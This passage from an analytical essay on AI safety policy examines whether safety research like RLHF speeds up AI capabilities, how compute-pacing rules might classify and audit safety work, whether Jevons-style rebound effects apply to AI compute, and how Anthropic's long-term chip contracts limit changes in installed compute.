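If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If A scores one point higher, its chance is 73 percent. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method from safety research, made models far more useful for very little compute. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When OpenAI applied RLHF to the 175-billion-parameter model, the feedback training used less than 2 percent of the compute used for GPT-3's main training. OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

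Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that the method advanced capabilities less than it seems to have. He thought RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and developers could fix the obvious problems in other ways. He expected RLHF to become more important, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway.

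He also argued more generally that "incidental capabilities progress from safety research is a small part of total progress". His reasons were that safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they aren't trying to speed it up, and adding people to the same problem brings diminishing returns. He allowed that the details of a particular case could show otherwise.

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a reply posted the same year, rejects the assumption that someone else would soon have done the work. It notes that few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and that commercial pressure on them was weak before ChatGPT. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason step by step. According to the reply, the technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Once it was widely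 known, companies trained models to reason this way and the models' capabilities improved significantly.

The chain-of-thought example shows that a useful idea could stay obscure for years when few people were looking. In 2026, many well-funded companies compete to find such ideas, so Christiano's claim that others would soon have found the same method is more plausible for new safety research than it was for early work on RLHF.

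OpenAI's data can partly test whether RLHF was commercially minor. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki describes development in two steps. Pretraining gives a model latent abilities by teaching it to predict a huge body of text, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring those abilities out. OpenAI tracks the first step with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). Log perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8.

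In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning models and other improvements after pretraining, apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger. If so, the family of methods that includes RLHF was very important within a couple of years of Christiano's post.

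The graph still doesn't measure what RLHF contributed, because much of the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models uses maths and programming problems that a computer can check, with no human preferences involved. The graph may also mislead. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. The data do make it hard to assume that a method from safety research will have a small effect, but they can't show when other researchers would have found RLHF if safety researchers had not.

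### Does a small push compound?

The reply's other main argument is that small advances compound, so if AI progress is exponential, a slight push now can bring dangerous systems significantly closer. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind objected that exponential growth doesn't have this effect.

The disagreement is easy to settle for the simplest model. Let *C* be capability, and suppose that it grows in proportion to its current level:

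d*C*/d*t* = *kC*.

Suppose capability doubles every year and a safety result raises it by 5 percent overnight. Without that result, the field would have made the same advance in log<sub>2</sub>(1.05) = 0.07 years, or about 26 days. Every later milestone therefore arrives 26 days early, whether it was two years away or ten, even though the difference in capability grows over time.

Another commenter suggested that the reply's claim might still hold if growth were faster than exponential. It doesn't, as long as the pace depends only on the capability already reached. If the pace is some function *f*(*C*), an advance from *C*<sub>0</sub> to *C*<sub>1</sub> saves

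∫ d*C* / *f*(*C*), taken from *C*<sub>0</sub> to *C*<sub>1</sub>,

which is the time the field would have taken to cover that distance. When compute also grows for other reasons, an early push has even less effect. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, a result that saves the whole first month of research brings the end forward by only about 11 days, because by then the company accumulates research capacity 2.8 times as fast.

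The push does compound if it changes the rate of growth and not just the level. If a safety result made capability grow 5 percent faster from then on, a milestone ten years away would arrive almost six months early. This would most likely happen through investment. In the reply's example, a discovery attracts $2 billion, which grows by 20 percent a year to about $12 billion after ten years. The commenter doubted that dollars were a sensible measure of capability. Still, RLHF helped make ChatGPT a good product, and ChatGPT drew money and competitors into the field. A safety method that leads to a popular product could speed up AI much more than its technical contribution alone would.

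Christiano also saw a drawback to avoiding RLHF: people would underestimate what AI systems could do, and progress would be slower at first but more abrupt later, when they realised their mistake. This is a kind of overhang, since the abilities would already exist but go unused. According to the reply, however, removing an overhang and discovering new capabilities are the same activity, and both leave less time to solve alignment.

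A commenter sympathetic to the reply said that using up an overhang early is clearly good only if someone would almost certainly use it up eventually, and if doing so early wouldn't attract more money or lead to further discoveries. These conditions don't show that Christiano was wrong about RLHF. But they are hard to meet, so his overhang argument is a poor general justification for safety work with large spillovers.

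The reply also warns that the contributions would add up if every alignment researcher dismissed their own as small. The total depends on how much safety research there is. If the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic reported for safety work in July 2026 was a fifth as useful for capabilities as the rest, it added the equivalent of 1.2 percentage points to the 94 that went directly to capability research. Christiano's "small part" would then be a little over 1 percent.

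His argument depends on safety research staying small, however, and the proposals in this debate would make it much larger. The next table keeps the spillover at one fifth and changes the share of research compute that goes to safety:

| Safety's share of research compute | Its part of the total effort behind capabilities |
|---|---|
| 6% (Anthropic in July 2026) | 1% |
| 12% | 3% |
| 33% | 9% |
| 83% (25 points for safety and 5 for capabilities) | 50% |

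The last row follows from the shares the AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026. Under that plan, safety research would advance capabilities as much as capability research would.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A company can also overstate its safety work by counting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of dozens of language models a general capability score, which was a weighted sum of its scores on common capability benchmarks. They used principal component analysis to choose the weights so that the sum captured as much of the variation among models as possible.

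They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means more capable models always score higher on safety, 0 means there is no relationship, and −1 means more capable models always score lower.

Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A developer could improve these scores just by training a larger model. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) did not rise with capability in the same way. More capable models did worse on safety in a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they knew more. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers concentrate on goals that they can separate from general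 capability by checking these correlations.

The study doesn't measure capability spillover. Even if capable models score well on a truthfulness test, that doesn't show that truthfulness research makes models more capable. A model can score higher because it is larger and knows more facts, or because researchers have made it more honest about the facts it already knows. But the finding does suggest a problem for regulation. If a regulator rewarded companies for improving on benchmarks like TruthfulQA, they could use their safety compute to train stronger models and still show progress.

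Pachocki proposes comparing developers by perplexity, another measure of general capability, which doesn't require choosing which skills to test. OpenAI hopes the proposal can inform shared safety standards. But perplexity would miss many spillovers from safety research. For example, RLHF, which takes place after pretraining, can make a model much more useful without helping it predict text. thezvi also warns that scores from different companies are hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently.

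The pacing proposals of 2026 are mostly about compute instead of scores, specifically whether the chips a company assigns to safety are really improving its models.

### What a spillover of one fifth would mean

Gan includes spillover by counting each unit of safety compute as 0.2 units of capability research. The pace at a given capability and date, compared with full speed, becomes

((*x* + 0.2*s*) / (*x*<sub>0</sub> + 0.2*s*<sub>0</sub>))<sup>ε</sup>,

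where *x* and *s* are the shares for capability research and safety, *x*<sub>0</sub> and *s*<sub>0</sub> are their starting values, and ε is the research elasticity.

In the reference case, capability research has 50 points of compute and safety has 5. The 5 points count as one, so the effective total is 51. After the company moves ten points from capability research to safety, the total is 40 + 3, or 43. It has fallen by eight points, not ten. With Gan's elasticity of one half, this is how spillover changes the effect of giving safety ten more points:

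| Where the ten points come from | No spillover | Spillover of one fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 11% slower, takeoff ends 1.3 months later | 8% slower, takeoff ends 1.0 month later |
| Customers | No change | 2% faster, takeoff ends about a week earlier |

If customers give up the compute, capability research keeps its 50 points and gains two more from the larger safety programme. Capability gains would then speed up slightly, while customers would receive less service. Capability gains would speed up by the same amount if the company instead bought ten more units of compute for safety. To leave the pace unchanged, the company would have to take two of the ten points from capability research and eight from customers.

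Spillover matters most when a plan leaves capability research very little compute. In the August plan of the AI Futures Project, increasing spillover from one fifth to two fifths would raise the effective compute for capability research from 10 points to 15. In the later example from Larsen and Dean, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute, but most of the freed compute goes to customers, and other research rises only from 4 to 11 percent. A spillover of one fifth from those 11 points would add about 2 to the 19, so a wrong guess about spillover would change the result much less.

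Gan also examines a regulator who must choose a fixed split of compute without knowing how safety research works. The regulator considers 13 possibilities, three of which include spillover. The split must stay within the limits on delay and lost services in all 13, and the regulator wants to avoid doing much worse than someone who knew which possibility was true.

In the ten cases without spillover, ignorance raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with the best split an informed regulator could choose. With spillover, the gap is as large as 5.9 points in the main case, in which customers can use all the compute freed when the takeoff ends. Learning whether spillover exists would remove that gap, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

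The gap arises mainly because the regulator gives safety too little compute. With the regulator's chosen split, spillover itself raises the modelled chance of catastrophe only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. But when safety research also speeds up capabilities, customers get better models sooner and lose fewer services overall. An informed regulator would therefore give safety more compute, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 53 percent.

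Gan tests only two spillover values, zero and one fifth, and assumes that the regulator can learn the true value for free and without error. Measuring a real spillover would be hard, partly because the average may depend on a few projects. Suppose a company runs 100 equally large safety projects, of which 99 don't advance capabilities at all and one advances them 20 times as much as a capability project of its size. The average spillover is one fifth, but an auditor who examined 20 projects at random would have an 80 percent chance of missing the one that advanced capabilities.

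### Deciding what counts as capability work

A rule that limits capability research needs a way to classify projects that advance both safety and capabilities. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) looks for a definition that experts would apply to projects in the same way. Cutting the compute it covers should also slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their work to get around it.

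Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all of these requirements. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use the rest of their compute to improve safety and to give outsiders access to models, which spreads power and information about what AI can do. Their definition can exempt "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If auditors found these exemptions too hard to apply, a regulator could drop one or both.

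In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability work than leave real capability work uncounted. Anthropic made a similar choice about mixed projects in its July estimate. Over-counting makes a cap harder to evade, but it can discourage useful safety research.

For example, suppose a company under a 15 percent cap uses 12 points of compute for pure capability research and 6 for safety research with a spillover of one fifth. If an auditor counts all 18 points, the company has to cut three. It would lose three points of effective capability work by cutting capability research but only 0.6 by cutting safety research, so a company that cares most about staying ahead will cut safety research. If the auditor instead exempts all 6 safety points, the company can add three points of capability research and has a reason to describe still more of its capability work as safety.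 A separate minimum for safety research would reduce the harm from over-counting, but auditors would then have to decide what counts toward it.

Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses little compute as negligible. This is reasonable for a rule about compute, since a small project barely changes the total. But RLHF used little compute and changed the industry, so even a cap that worked as intended could allow a safety method that needs little compute to speed up AI a great deal.

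Lifland warns that companies could evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. A loosely defined safety category would make evasion easier. IFP's plan targets a list of risky research activities, so auditors would not have to judge how much every safety project helps capabilities. They would still have to recognise a listed activity when a company called it something else, and spillovers from unlisted work would continue.

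### Requiring companies to publish

The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute, or to donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits, so that regulators would not have to distinguish safety research from capability research. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would pay for all the chips but share the benefits with every competitor. It would gain more by doing that research under its capability allowance, where it could keep the results secret.

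Complete openness would make some safety research less useful. Researchers learn most about a company's models by testing its real code and methods, but the company won't use these in experiments if it has to reveal them. The project suggests exceptions for material such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the researchers disclosed any capability progress.

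The project's starting minimum of about 5 percent is low enough that the rule would not do much harm even if companies used all of that compute for capabilities. That worst case would add 5 percentage points to capability research, the same amount the project expects from a 25 percent minimum with a spillover of one fifth.

When a company publishes its safety research, it loses its private gain from any spillover into capabilities, but the spillover remains. Its total effect may even grow, because every company can use what the others discover. Suppose three companies each give 25 points of compute to safety, and each produces a spillover worth 5 points of capability research. If they keep their results secret, each gains 5 points. If they publish and their discoveries don't overlap, each gains 15. Publication would then have to discourage companies from producing two thirds of the spillover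 to bring each company's gain back to 5 points. If the discoveries overlapped more, a smaller reduction would be enough. Companies abroad could also use the results, including companies that no American rule covers.

The project also considers an alternative that keeps the research private. Auditors would check that the compute goes to safety and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its best models. The regulator would then adjust the safety minimum based on these gains. This avoids giving discoveries to competitors, but auditors would have to predict which insights will matter. In 2017, when researchers were using RLHF to train simulated robots and video game agents, few auditors would have guessed how useful it would be for language models.

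## What does research on rebound effects predict?

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would increase the amount people used. An engine that burns less coal for the same work makes the work cheaper, so people find more work for engines to do. Something similar could happen with AI if moving compute to safety research made another use of AI cheaper or more attractive. Part of the growth that the move was meant to prevent would then happen anyway. In this section, "growth" mostly means growth in the amount of compute people use, and sometimes growth in the revenue that pays for more of it.

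### How to measure a rebound

*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) applies Jevons's idea to AI's environmental impact and distinguishes several kinds of rebound. A direct rebound occurs when greater efficiency lowers a product's price and people use more of it. An indirect rebound occurs when people spend the savings on something else, as when the owner of a fuel-efficient car puts the money towards a flight. An economy-wide rebound involves changes across many industries, including new ones that cheap energy makes possible. Energy economists often use "economy-wide" more broadly to mean the net result of all these adjustments in a country or the world.

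The usual formula is

rebound = 1 − actual saving / expected saving.

Rebound is the percentage of the expected saving that people lose by changing their behaviour. At 100 percent, they save nothing. Above 100 percent, total use rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox or backfire.

Suppose engineers double a model's efficiency, so that each task takes half as much compute, and the company halves its price per task. If customers asked for the same number of tasks as before, compute use would fall by 50 percent. How many more tasks they ask for depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is a constant η, halving the price multiplies the number of tasks by 2<sup>η</sup>. Each task takes half the compute, so total compute changes by a factor of

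2<sup>η</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>η − 1</sup>.

| Price elasticity of demand | Change in compute use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50% | 0% |
| 0.6 | −24% | 52% |
| 1.0 | No change | 100% |
| 1.2 | +15% | 130% |

An elasticity of 1 is therefore the dividing line between saving compute and using more of it.

Rebound is measured against what people would have used without the improvement, so total use can rise even when the rebound is below 100 percent. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute this year and would have needed 300 next year because it is gaining customers. Efficiency doubles, so it expects to need 150, but lower prices attract extra work and it uses 200. Its compute use has doubled, but it has saved 100 of the expected 150 units, so the rebound is 33 percent.

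### What energy studies found

Energy economists have studied rebounds for far longer than AI researchers have, and they still disagree about how large rebounds are. According to a review by Stern (2020), Steve Sorrell concluded in 2009 that most arguments for backfire were rhetorical, anecdotal or dependent on simple and restrictive models. He could not tell whether backfire was common, though he thought economy-wide rebounds were probably larger than people usually assumed.

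*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies. Of these, 21 used computable general equilibrium models, which simulate how prices and production adjust throughout an economy when one part becomes more efficient, and 12 used other methods. In most of the studies, the estimated economy-wide rebound was 50 percent or more. If better technology was expected to cut a country's energy use by 20 percent, a 50 percent rebound would reduce that cut to 10 percent.

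The 50 percent figure is less solid than the number of studies suggests. The size of a simulated rebound depends heavily on how easily the modeller assumes firms can replace labour or machinery with energy. The studies also differed so much in their methods and in the kinds of rebound they included that Brockway and colleagues did not try to combine them statistically. In the University of Sussex's *Why ‘rebound effects’ may cut energy savings in half* (2021), the same researchers call economy-wide effects "extremely difficult to measure". Sorrell worked on both the 2009 and 2021 reviews, so their agreement that rebounds are large is not independent confirmation.

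The historical record also doesn't show whether efficiency raised total energy use or just slowed its rise. Brockway and colleagues report that between 1971 and 2018, the world economy grew by 3.1 percent a year and primary energy use by 2.0 percent. At those rates, the economy grew to about four times its 1971 size and energy use to about two and a half times its 1971 level. The world used less energy for each dollar of output, but it has never reduced its total energy use for long while its economy grew. Brockway and colleagues see large rebounds as one possible explanation, but growing populations and incomes would have raised energy use in any case.

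They also criticise the models behind well-known global energy forecasts. Most of these models include only some of the ways a rebound can happen, so the forecasts may underestimate future energy demand. Gan's model of an AI takeoff leaves rebounds out altogether, because it takes installed compute as given.

### Evidence from the market for AI

AI companies keep making their chips and models more efficient while using more of both. Luccioni and colleagues mention that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than the year before, despite efficiency improvements. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly describes falling prices and growing use as "consistent with a Jevons-like rebound", though use could also be growing because AI has become better. Past forecasts give another reason for caution. Luccioni and colleagues note that around the dot-com boom, some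 forecasters predicted a surge in the energy use of computing that never came, partly because data centres became much more efficient.

Estimating the rebound requires knowing how customers respond to price. The best public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models at per-token prices.

Aubakirova, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *State of AI*, plotted the use of each model on OpenRouter against its price. A model that cost 10 percent less had only about 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, which implies an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. But expensive models tend to be better, and people use better models more, so the comparison hides much of the effect of price.

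Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, addressed this problem by comparing companies that sell access to the same open model at different prices. Differences in use between these companies can't be due to the model's quality. Their 32,539 daily observations cover prices, speed and token use. When they compared all models on the same dates, the elasticity was 0.55. It rose to 1.08 when they allowed for lasting differences between models. Their preferred estimate, which also allows for differences between sellers and daily changes in each model's popularity, was 1.11.

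Demirer and colleagues interpret their elasticity of 1.11 as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run. An elasticity of 1.11 would mean a slight paradox if it applied to the whole market, but theirs measures the response to one seller's price. When a seller cuts its price by 10 percent and sells 11 percent more, many of the new customers may have come from another seller of the same model, which would add little to total sales. OpenRouter also chooses the seller automatically for many requests, partly by price, so some of the response comes from its software. The elasticity for the whole market must be smaller, and Demirer and colleagues expect it to be much smaller.

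The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. If those numbers did apply to the whole market, doubling efficiency could reduce compute use by a fifth or increase it by more than 40 percent.

Lisk (2026) used 27 weeks of OpenRouter data to estimate how much customers switch between products. Among the ten largest products, a 10 percent price increase for one raised use of another of the same kind (open or proprietary) by about 1.3 percent on average. But Lisk had to assume the size of the total market, so the study can't show how total use responds to price.

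### A rebound that takes longer

Short-run estimates may miss most of the effect, because a company may need a year after a price cut to build a product that uses the cheaper AI. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that use has grown enormously while the price of a model as good as GPT-4 has fallen about a thousandfold in two years.

Despite that price drop, the average price customers paid per token stayed about the same, because they moved to newer and better models. Much of the efficiency gain went into better answers. This change in models makes a long-run rebound hard to estimate from token counts, since a token from a larger model takes more compute than a token from a smaller one.

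Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, propose a reason why the long-run response could be large. When tokens get cheaper, developers don't just run the same software more often. They redesign it, for example by letting an agent reason for longer, remember more or use more tools. Total token use is the number of tasks times the tokens per task, so its elasticity is the sum of two parts:

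elasticity of tokens = elasticity of tasks + elasticity of tokens per task.

If a 1 percent price cut led to 0.6 percent more tasks and 0.5 percent more tokens per task, the total elasticity would be 1.1. Total spending on tokens would rise even though both parts are below 1. Zhang and Zhang call this a "structural Jevons paradox".

Zhang and Zhang then simulated a market with four AI companies and about 50 software developers. After a 50 percent price cut, the developers' agents reasoned 45 percent more deeply, had 38 percent more memory and used 25 percent more tools. The elasticity was 1.42. Zhang and Zhang set some of the model's parameters to fit known facts about the industry, but the simulated developers behaved as the equations required. They did not observe real developers redesigning their software after a price cut, so the simulation is not empirical evidence for the paradox, although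 they write that it "empirically validates" it.

Even the 1.42 needs care, because a halved price is too large a change for simple percentages. If it meant that token use rose by 1.42 times 50 percent, or 71 percent, then total spending on tokens would have fallen by about 15 percent. Zhang and Zhang report that spending rose, so they presumably calculated the percentages in another way. The next table uses the constant-elasticity formula from earlier and shows what would happen to compute use if efficiency doubled and each estimate applied to the whole market:

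| What the estimate compares | Elasticity | Measured or assumed? | Change in compute use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models with different prices | 0.05–0.07 | Measured, but better models cost more | −48% |
| All models and sellers on the same dates | 0.55 | Measured, with the same problem | −27% |
| Sellers of the same open model | 1.11 | Measured, but includes switching between sellers | +8% |
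| Simulated developers | 1.42 | Assumed | +34% |

The measured estimates are consistent with a wide range of market responses. They make a large partial rebound plausible and a short-run Jevons paradox less plausible. Zhang and Zhang's mechanism is a good reason to expect a larger rebound over several years, but nobody has measured its strength.

The elasticity may also change. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) rates independent developers as very sensitive to price and companies with AI built into their products as much less so. It predicts that the market will become less sensitive as business use grows. Aubakirova and colleagues predict the opposite, because models of similar quality will be easier to swap. Both could be right, since customers may switch more readily to a cheaper model without using more AI in total.

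A rebound also requires prices to fall. Demirer and colleagues found that companies with closed models usually keep the launch price for as long as they sell the model, and that fewer than 2 percent of these models changed price in any given week. If a company doubled its efficiency but cut its price by only a quarter, an elasticity of 1.2 would no longer produce a Jevons paradox, and compute use would fall by 29 percent. The rest of the saving would become profit, which the company could spend on something else.

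### Is moving compute a saving at all?

Rebound theory is about doing the same work with fewer resources. A company that moves ten units of compute from capability research to safety research still has the same number of chips and hasn't made anything more efficient. The expected saving in installed compute is therefore zero, and the rebound formula is undefined because it divides by that saving.

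The formula works when applied only to capability research. If the company expects to take ten units away from capability research, but the move causes it to buy four extra units for that research, the rebound is 40 percent. A capability spillover of one fifth likewise acts like a rebound of 20 percent. But neither effect comes from a lower price, so the token elasticities don't indicate how large either would be.

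If anything, moving compute to safety research makes it scarcer for the researchers who lose it. Run-time safeguards also make each request more expensive, which reverses the rebound effect. Suppose monitoring adds 5 percent to the compute for each request, and the company raises its price by 5 percent. With an elasticity of 0.6, customers make 2.9 percent fewer requests, and total compute use rises by 2 percent instead of 5. With an elasticity of 1.2, they make 5.7 percent fewer requests, and compute use falls by 1 percent. So if AI is subject to a Jevons paradox, which requires an elasticity above 1, costly safeguards should reduce compute use, as long as customers pay for them and get nothing they value in return.

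Redirecting compute and funding to safety research would cause a true rebound only if it made AI cheaper or more attractive to someone, or saved money that was then spent on more AI. This might happen in three ways.

### Cheaper inference

If a company moves compute from capability research to safety research, customers get none of it, so there is no reason for prices to fall. Several pacing proposals, however, would give most of that compute to customers. The AI Futures Project's minimum of 70 percent for customers would be 56 percent more than the 45 percent they have in Gan's reference case.

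The company might have to cut its prices to sell that much more. Whether its revenue rises then depends on the same dividing line as the Jevons paradox, an elasticity of 1:

| Price elasticity of demand | Price cut needed to sell 56% more | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 52% | −26% |
| 1.0 | 36% | No change |
| 1.11 | 33% | +4% |
| 1.42 | 27% | +14% |

Customers get much more service in every row, and installed compute is the same at first. Over time, a change in revenue could affect how many chips the company buys. Demirer and colleagues' reading of their data implies that the short-run elasticity for the whole market is below 1. If so, giving customers a lot more compute would reduce the company's revenue from them, which would slow capability research further.

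The table's estimates would be too pessimistic for a company with more demand than it can serve, as Anthropic has had. Such a company could sell some of the extra compute at current prices to customers who had been waiting, and would need to cut prices only after serving them. If it could sell all the extra compute at current prices, its revenue would rise by 56 percent. A rebound through this channel is therefore most likely while customers are short of compute, and it would come from ending rationing rather than from greater efficiency.

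### Safer products

People might use AI more if they trusted it more, so a company that spent more on safety could end up with more customers, revenue and chips. This argument is stronger than the one about prices because it doesn't require anything to become cheaper, but it is harder to test.

The OpenRouter data contain some hints about why users pay more for some models. Aubakirova and colleagues infer from the heavy use of expensive Anthropic and OpenAI models that users will pay more for a model that is significantly better or has a "trust advantage". Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, yet had only about a quarter of the market by December 2025. They suggest that customers may worry about privacy, reputation or support, or that the benchmarks miss real differences in quality. Neither study separates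 trust from quality, and trusting a company with one's data is different from believing that its models are safe.

Even if safety attracts customers, they may come from other AI companies. Demirer and colleagues looked at total token use around major model releases and found no unusual jumps, except for xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it mostly replaced earlier Sonnet models. If a model with better safety training had a similar effect, its developer would keep or gain customers, but total AI use would grow little in the short run. Total use could grow more if businesses that avoid AI because they consider it unsafe began using it, but many of them would not show up in the study's data, which comes from a marketplace for software developers.

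### Savings spent on more AI

A company that moves part of a fixed budget to safety research saves nothing, so it has no extra money for other AI work. Safety research produces savings only if it reduces the money or compute that AI work requires, as it did when the compute overhead of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers fell from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent. That cut the total compute for a protected request by about 18 percent.

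This is a real efficiency gain, so rebound theory applies directly. If Anthropic lowered its prices to match and the elasticity was 0.6, customers would make about 13 percent more requests. Compute use would fall by 8 percent instead of 18, a rebound of nearly 60 percent. But since companies with closed models rarely cut their prices, Anthropic may well have kept the savings.

The savings could be large. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. If it had been running the older classifiers on every request, switching to the newer ones would have saved about $540 million. That is a generous upper limit, because the company might never have used such expensive classifiers on all its traffic. If it spent the savings on research compute and divided that compute as it did in July, 94 percent would go to capability research. That would be an indirect rebound,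 like a driver spending fuel savings on a flight.

When safety checks become cheaper, a company may also run more of them. Classifiers that cost a twentieth as much are worth using on traffic that wasn't worth protecting before. This rebound would increase the compute used for safety, which most advocates of safety research would welcome.

### Why the energy numbers don't carry over

The energy studies start with an improvement that lowers the cost of a service. Moving compute to safety research usually doesn't do that, and when it does, as with the classifiers, the gain is a side effect of particular projects. The 50 percent figure from those studies therefore shouldn't be used to predict how much of any slowdown in AI would be offset.

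The motives also differ. A factory uses more energy when energy becomes cheaper, but an AI company wants research compute largely to stay ahead of its rivals, and it may want more after losing some, even at a higher price. If the company replaced every unit it had moved to safety research, the result would look like a 100 percent rebound, but competition would have caused it, so a prediction based on token prices would leave out the cause.

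The rebound also depends on supply. If cheaper AI makes people want 15 percent more compute, they can't have it until someone builds the chips and data centres. Until then, the extra demand raises prices or lengthens queues, which limits the rebound. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* makes the related point that AI can become more efficient for each user while the whole system stays congested.

A legal cap can also block some of these routes. If the law limits capability research to 15 percent of a company's compute, the company can't put all the compute it saves on classifiers into capability research. It can still buy more chips and use 15 percent of them for capability research. To regain ten units of capability research this way, it would have to add about 67 units of compute, most of which would go to customers or safety. A cap therefore makes a rebound in capability research expensive,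 but it may encourage growth in installed compute.

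## Do chip purchases fall, or do others use the chips?

Moving compute from capability research to safety research doesn't immediately change how many chips a company has. Over time, the company may earn less and order fewer chips if its models improve more slowly. Other companies may take over the capability research it gave up, and it may quickly make up the postponed progress once it resumes that research. Growth here means installed compute in the discussion of investment, and the pace of capability gains in the discussion of rivals and timing.

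### Why purchases hardly react at first

By November 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost entirely for chips and data centres, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months. In the second quarter, the company spent on compute at an annual rate of about $22 billion, so its existing contracts could roughly triple its yearly compute spending. It owes the money whether it uses the chips for capability or safety experiments.

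Anthropic can't easily get out of most of these contracts. In September, a draft of its share-offering prospectus described at least $518 billion of spending with six partners. About 80 percent of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. If Anthropic uses less than it promised to buy from Google, it has to pay the difference. Running a chip that is already paid for costs little more than leaving it idle, so a company in this position will look for another use for the chip.

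About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Anthropic has to pay the remaining amount, about $682 billion or 76 percent, in almost any case. One of the flexible contracts, with SpaceX's AI unit for up to $120.5 billion, allows termination on 90 days' notice from March.

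Short-term purchases can change even faster. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute when demand exceeded its contracted capacity. A company that wanted less compute would probably stop buying this expensive capacity first. But moving compute to safety research doesn't reduce the total amount a company wants.

Gan cites these long commitments to justify treating installed compute as fixed. Gan concedes that a company that couldn't use its freed compute would eventually build less, but only after the 30 months over which Gan uses the model to compare policies. However, Tom's Hardware reports lead times of 12 to 18 months, so if a company cut its orders six months after a shift, its deliveries would start to fall between months 18 and 24. That is within the 30 months, though Gan's 18-month takeoff would be over or nearly over by then.

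### How purchases could fall later

Slower capability research delays new models, which may leave a company with less revenue to spend on chips. For a rough upper limit on this effect, suppose the extreme case in which revenue depends only on how good the company's models are, and the company always spends the same fraction of it on chips. Moving ten percentage points of compute from capability research to safety delays the end of Gan's takeoff by 1.3 months. If revenue and chip orders are delayed by the same amount, and compute doubles every six months, the company has 14 percent fewer chips on any given date than it would have had. Halving its research compute instead would cause a delay of 4.1 months and leave it with 38 percent fewer chips.

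Those are large losses compared with the path the company would otherwise have followed, but its compute would still double every six months. Fewer chips would also delay later models a little more. The real effect is probably smaller, because revenue also depends on how many customers a company can serve. As long as Anthropic is short of compute, it can earn more by serving more customers with its existing models.

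Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144 percent in the second, according to Infobae. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi attributes the slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models were less useful in practice than those of its rivals. If he is right, falling behind rivals can reduce a company's revenue growth within a quarter. But if a law slowed every company equally, none would lose customers to a competitor with better models, though some businesses might wait longer before buying AI.

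Anthropic also signed its contracts on the assumption that its revenue will keep growing. About $447.5 billion of its commitments fall due by the end of 2030, which works out at about $116 billion a year after the first 12 months. Its revenue at the third-quarter rate is $68 billion a year. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's bills are fixed even though its customers can leave at any time.

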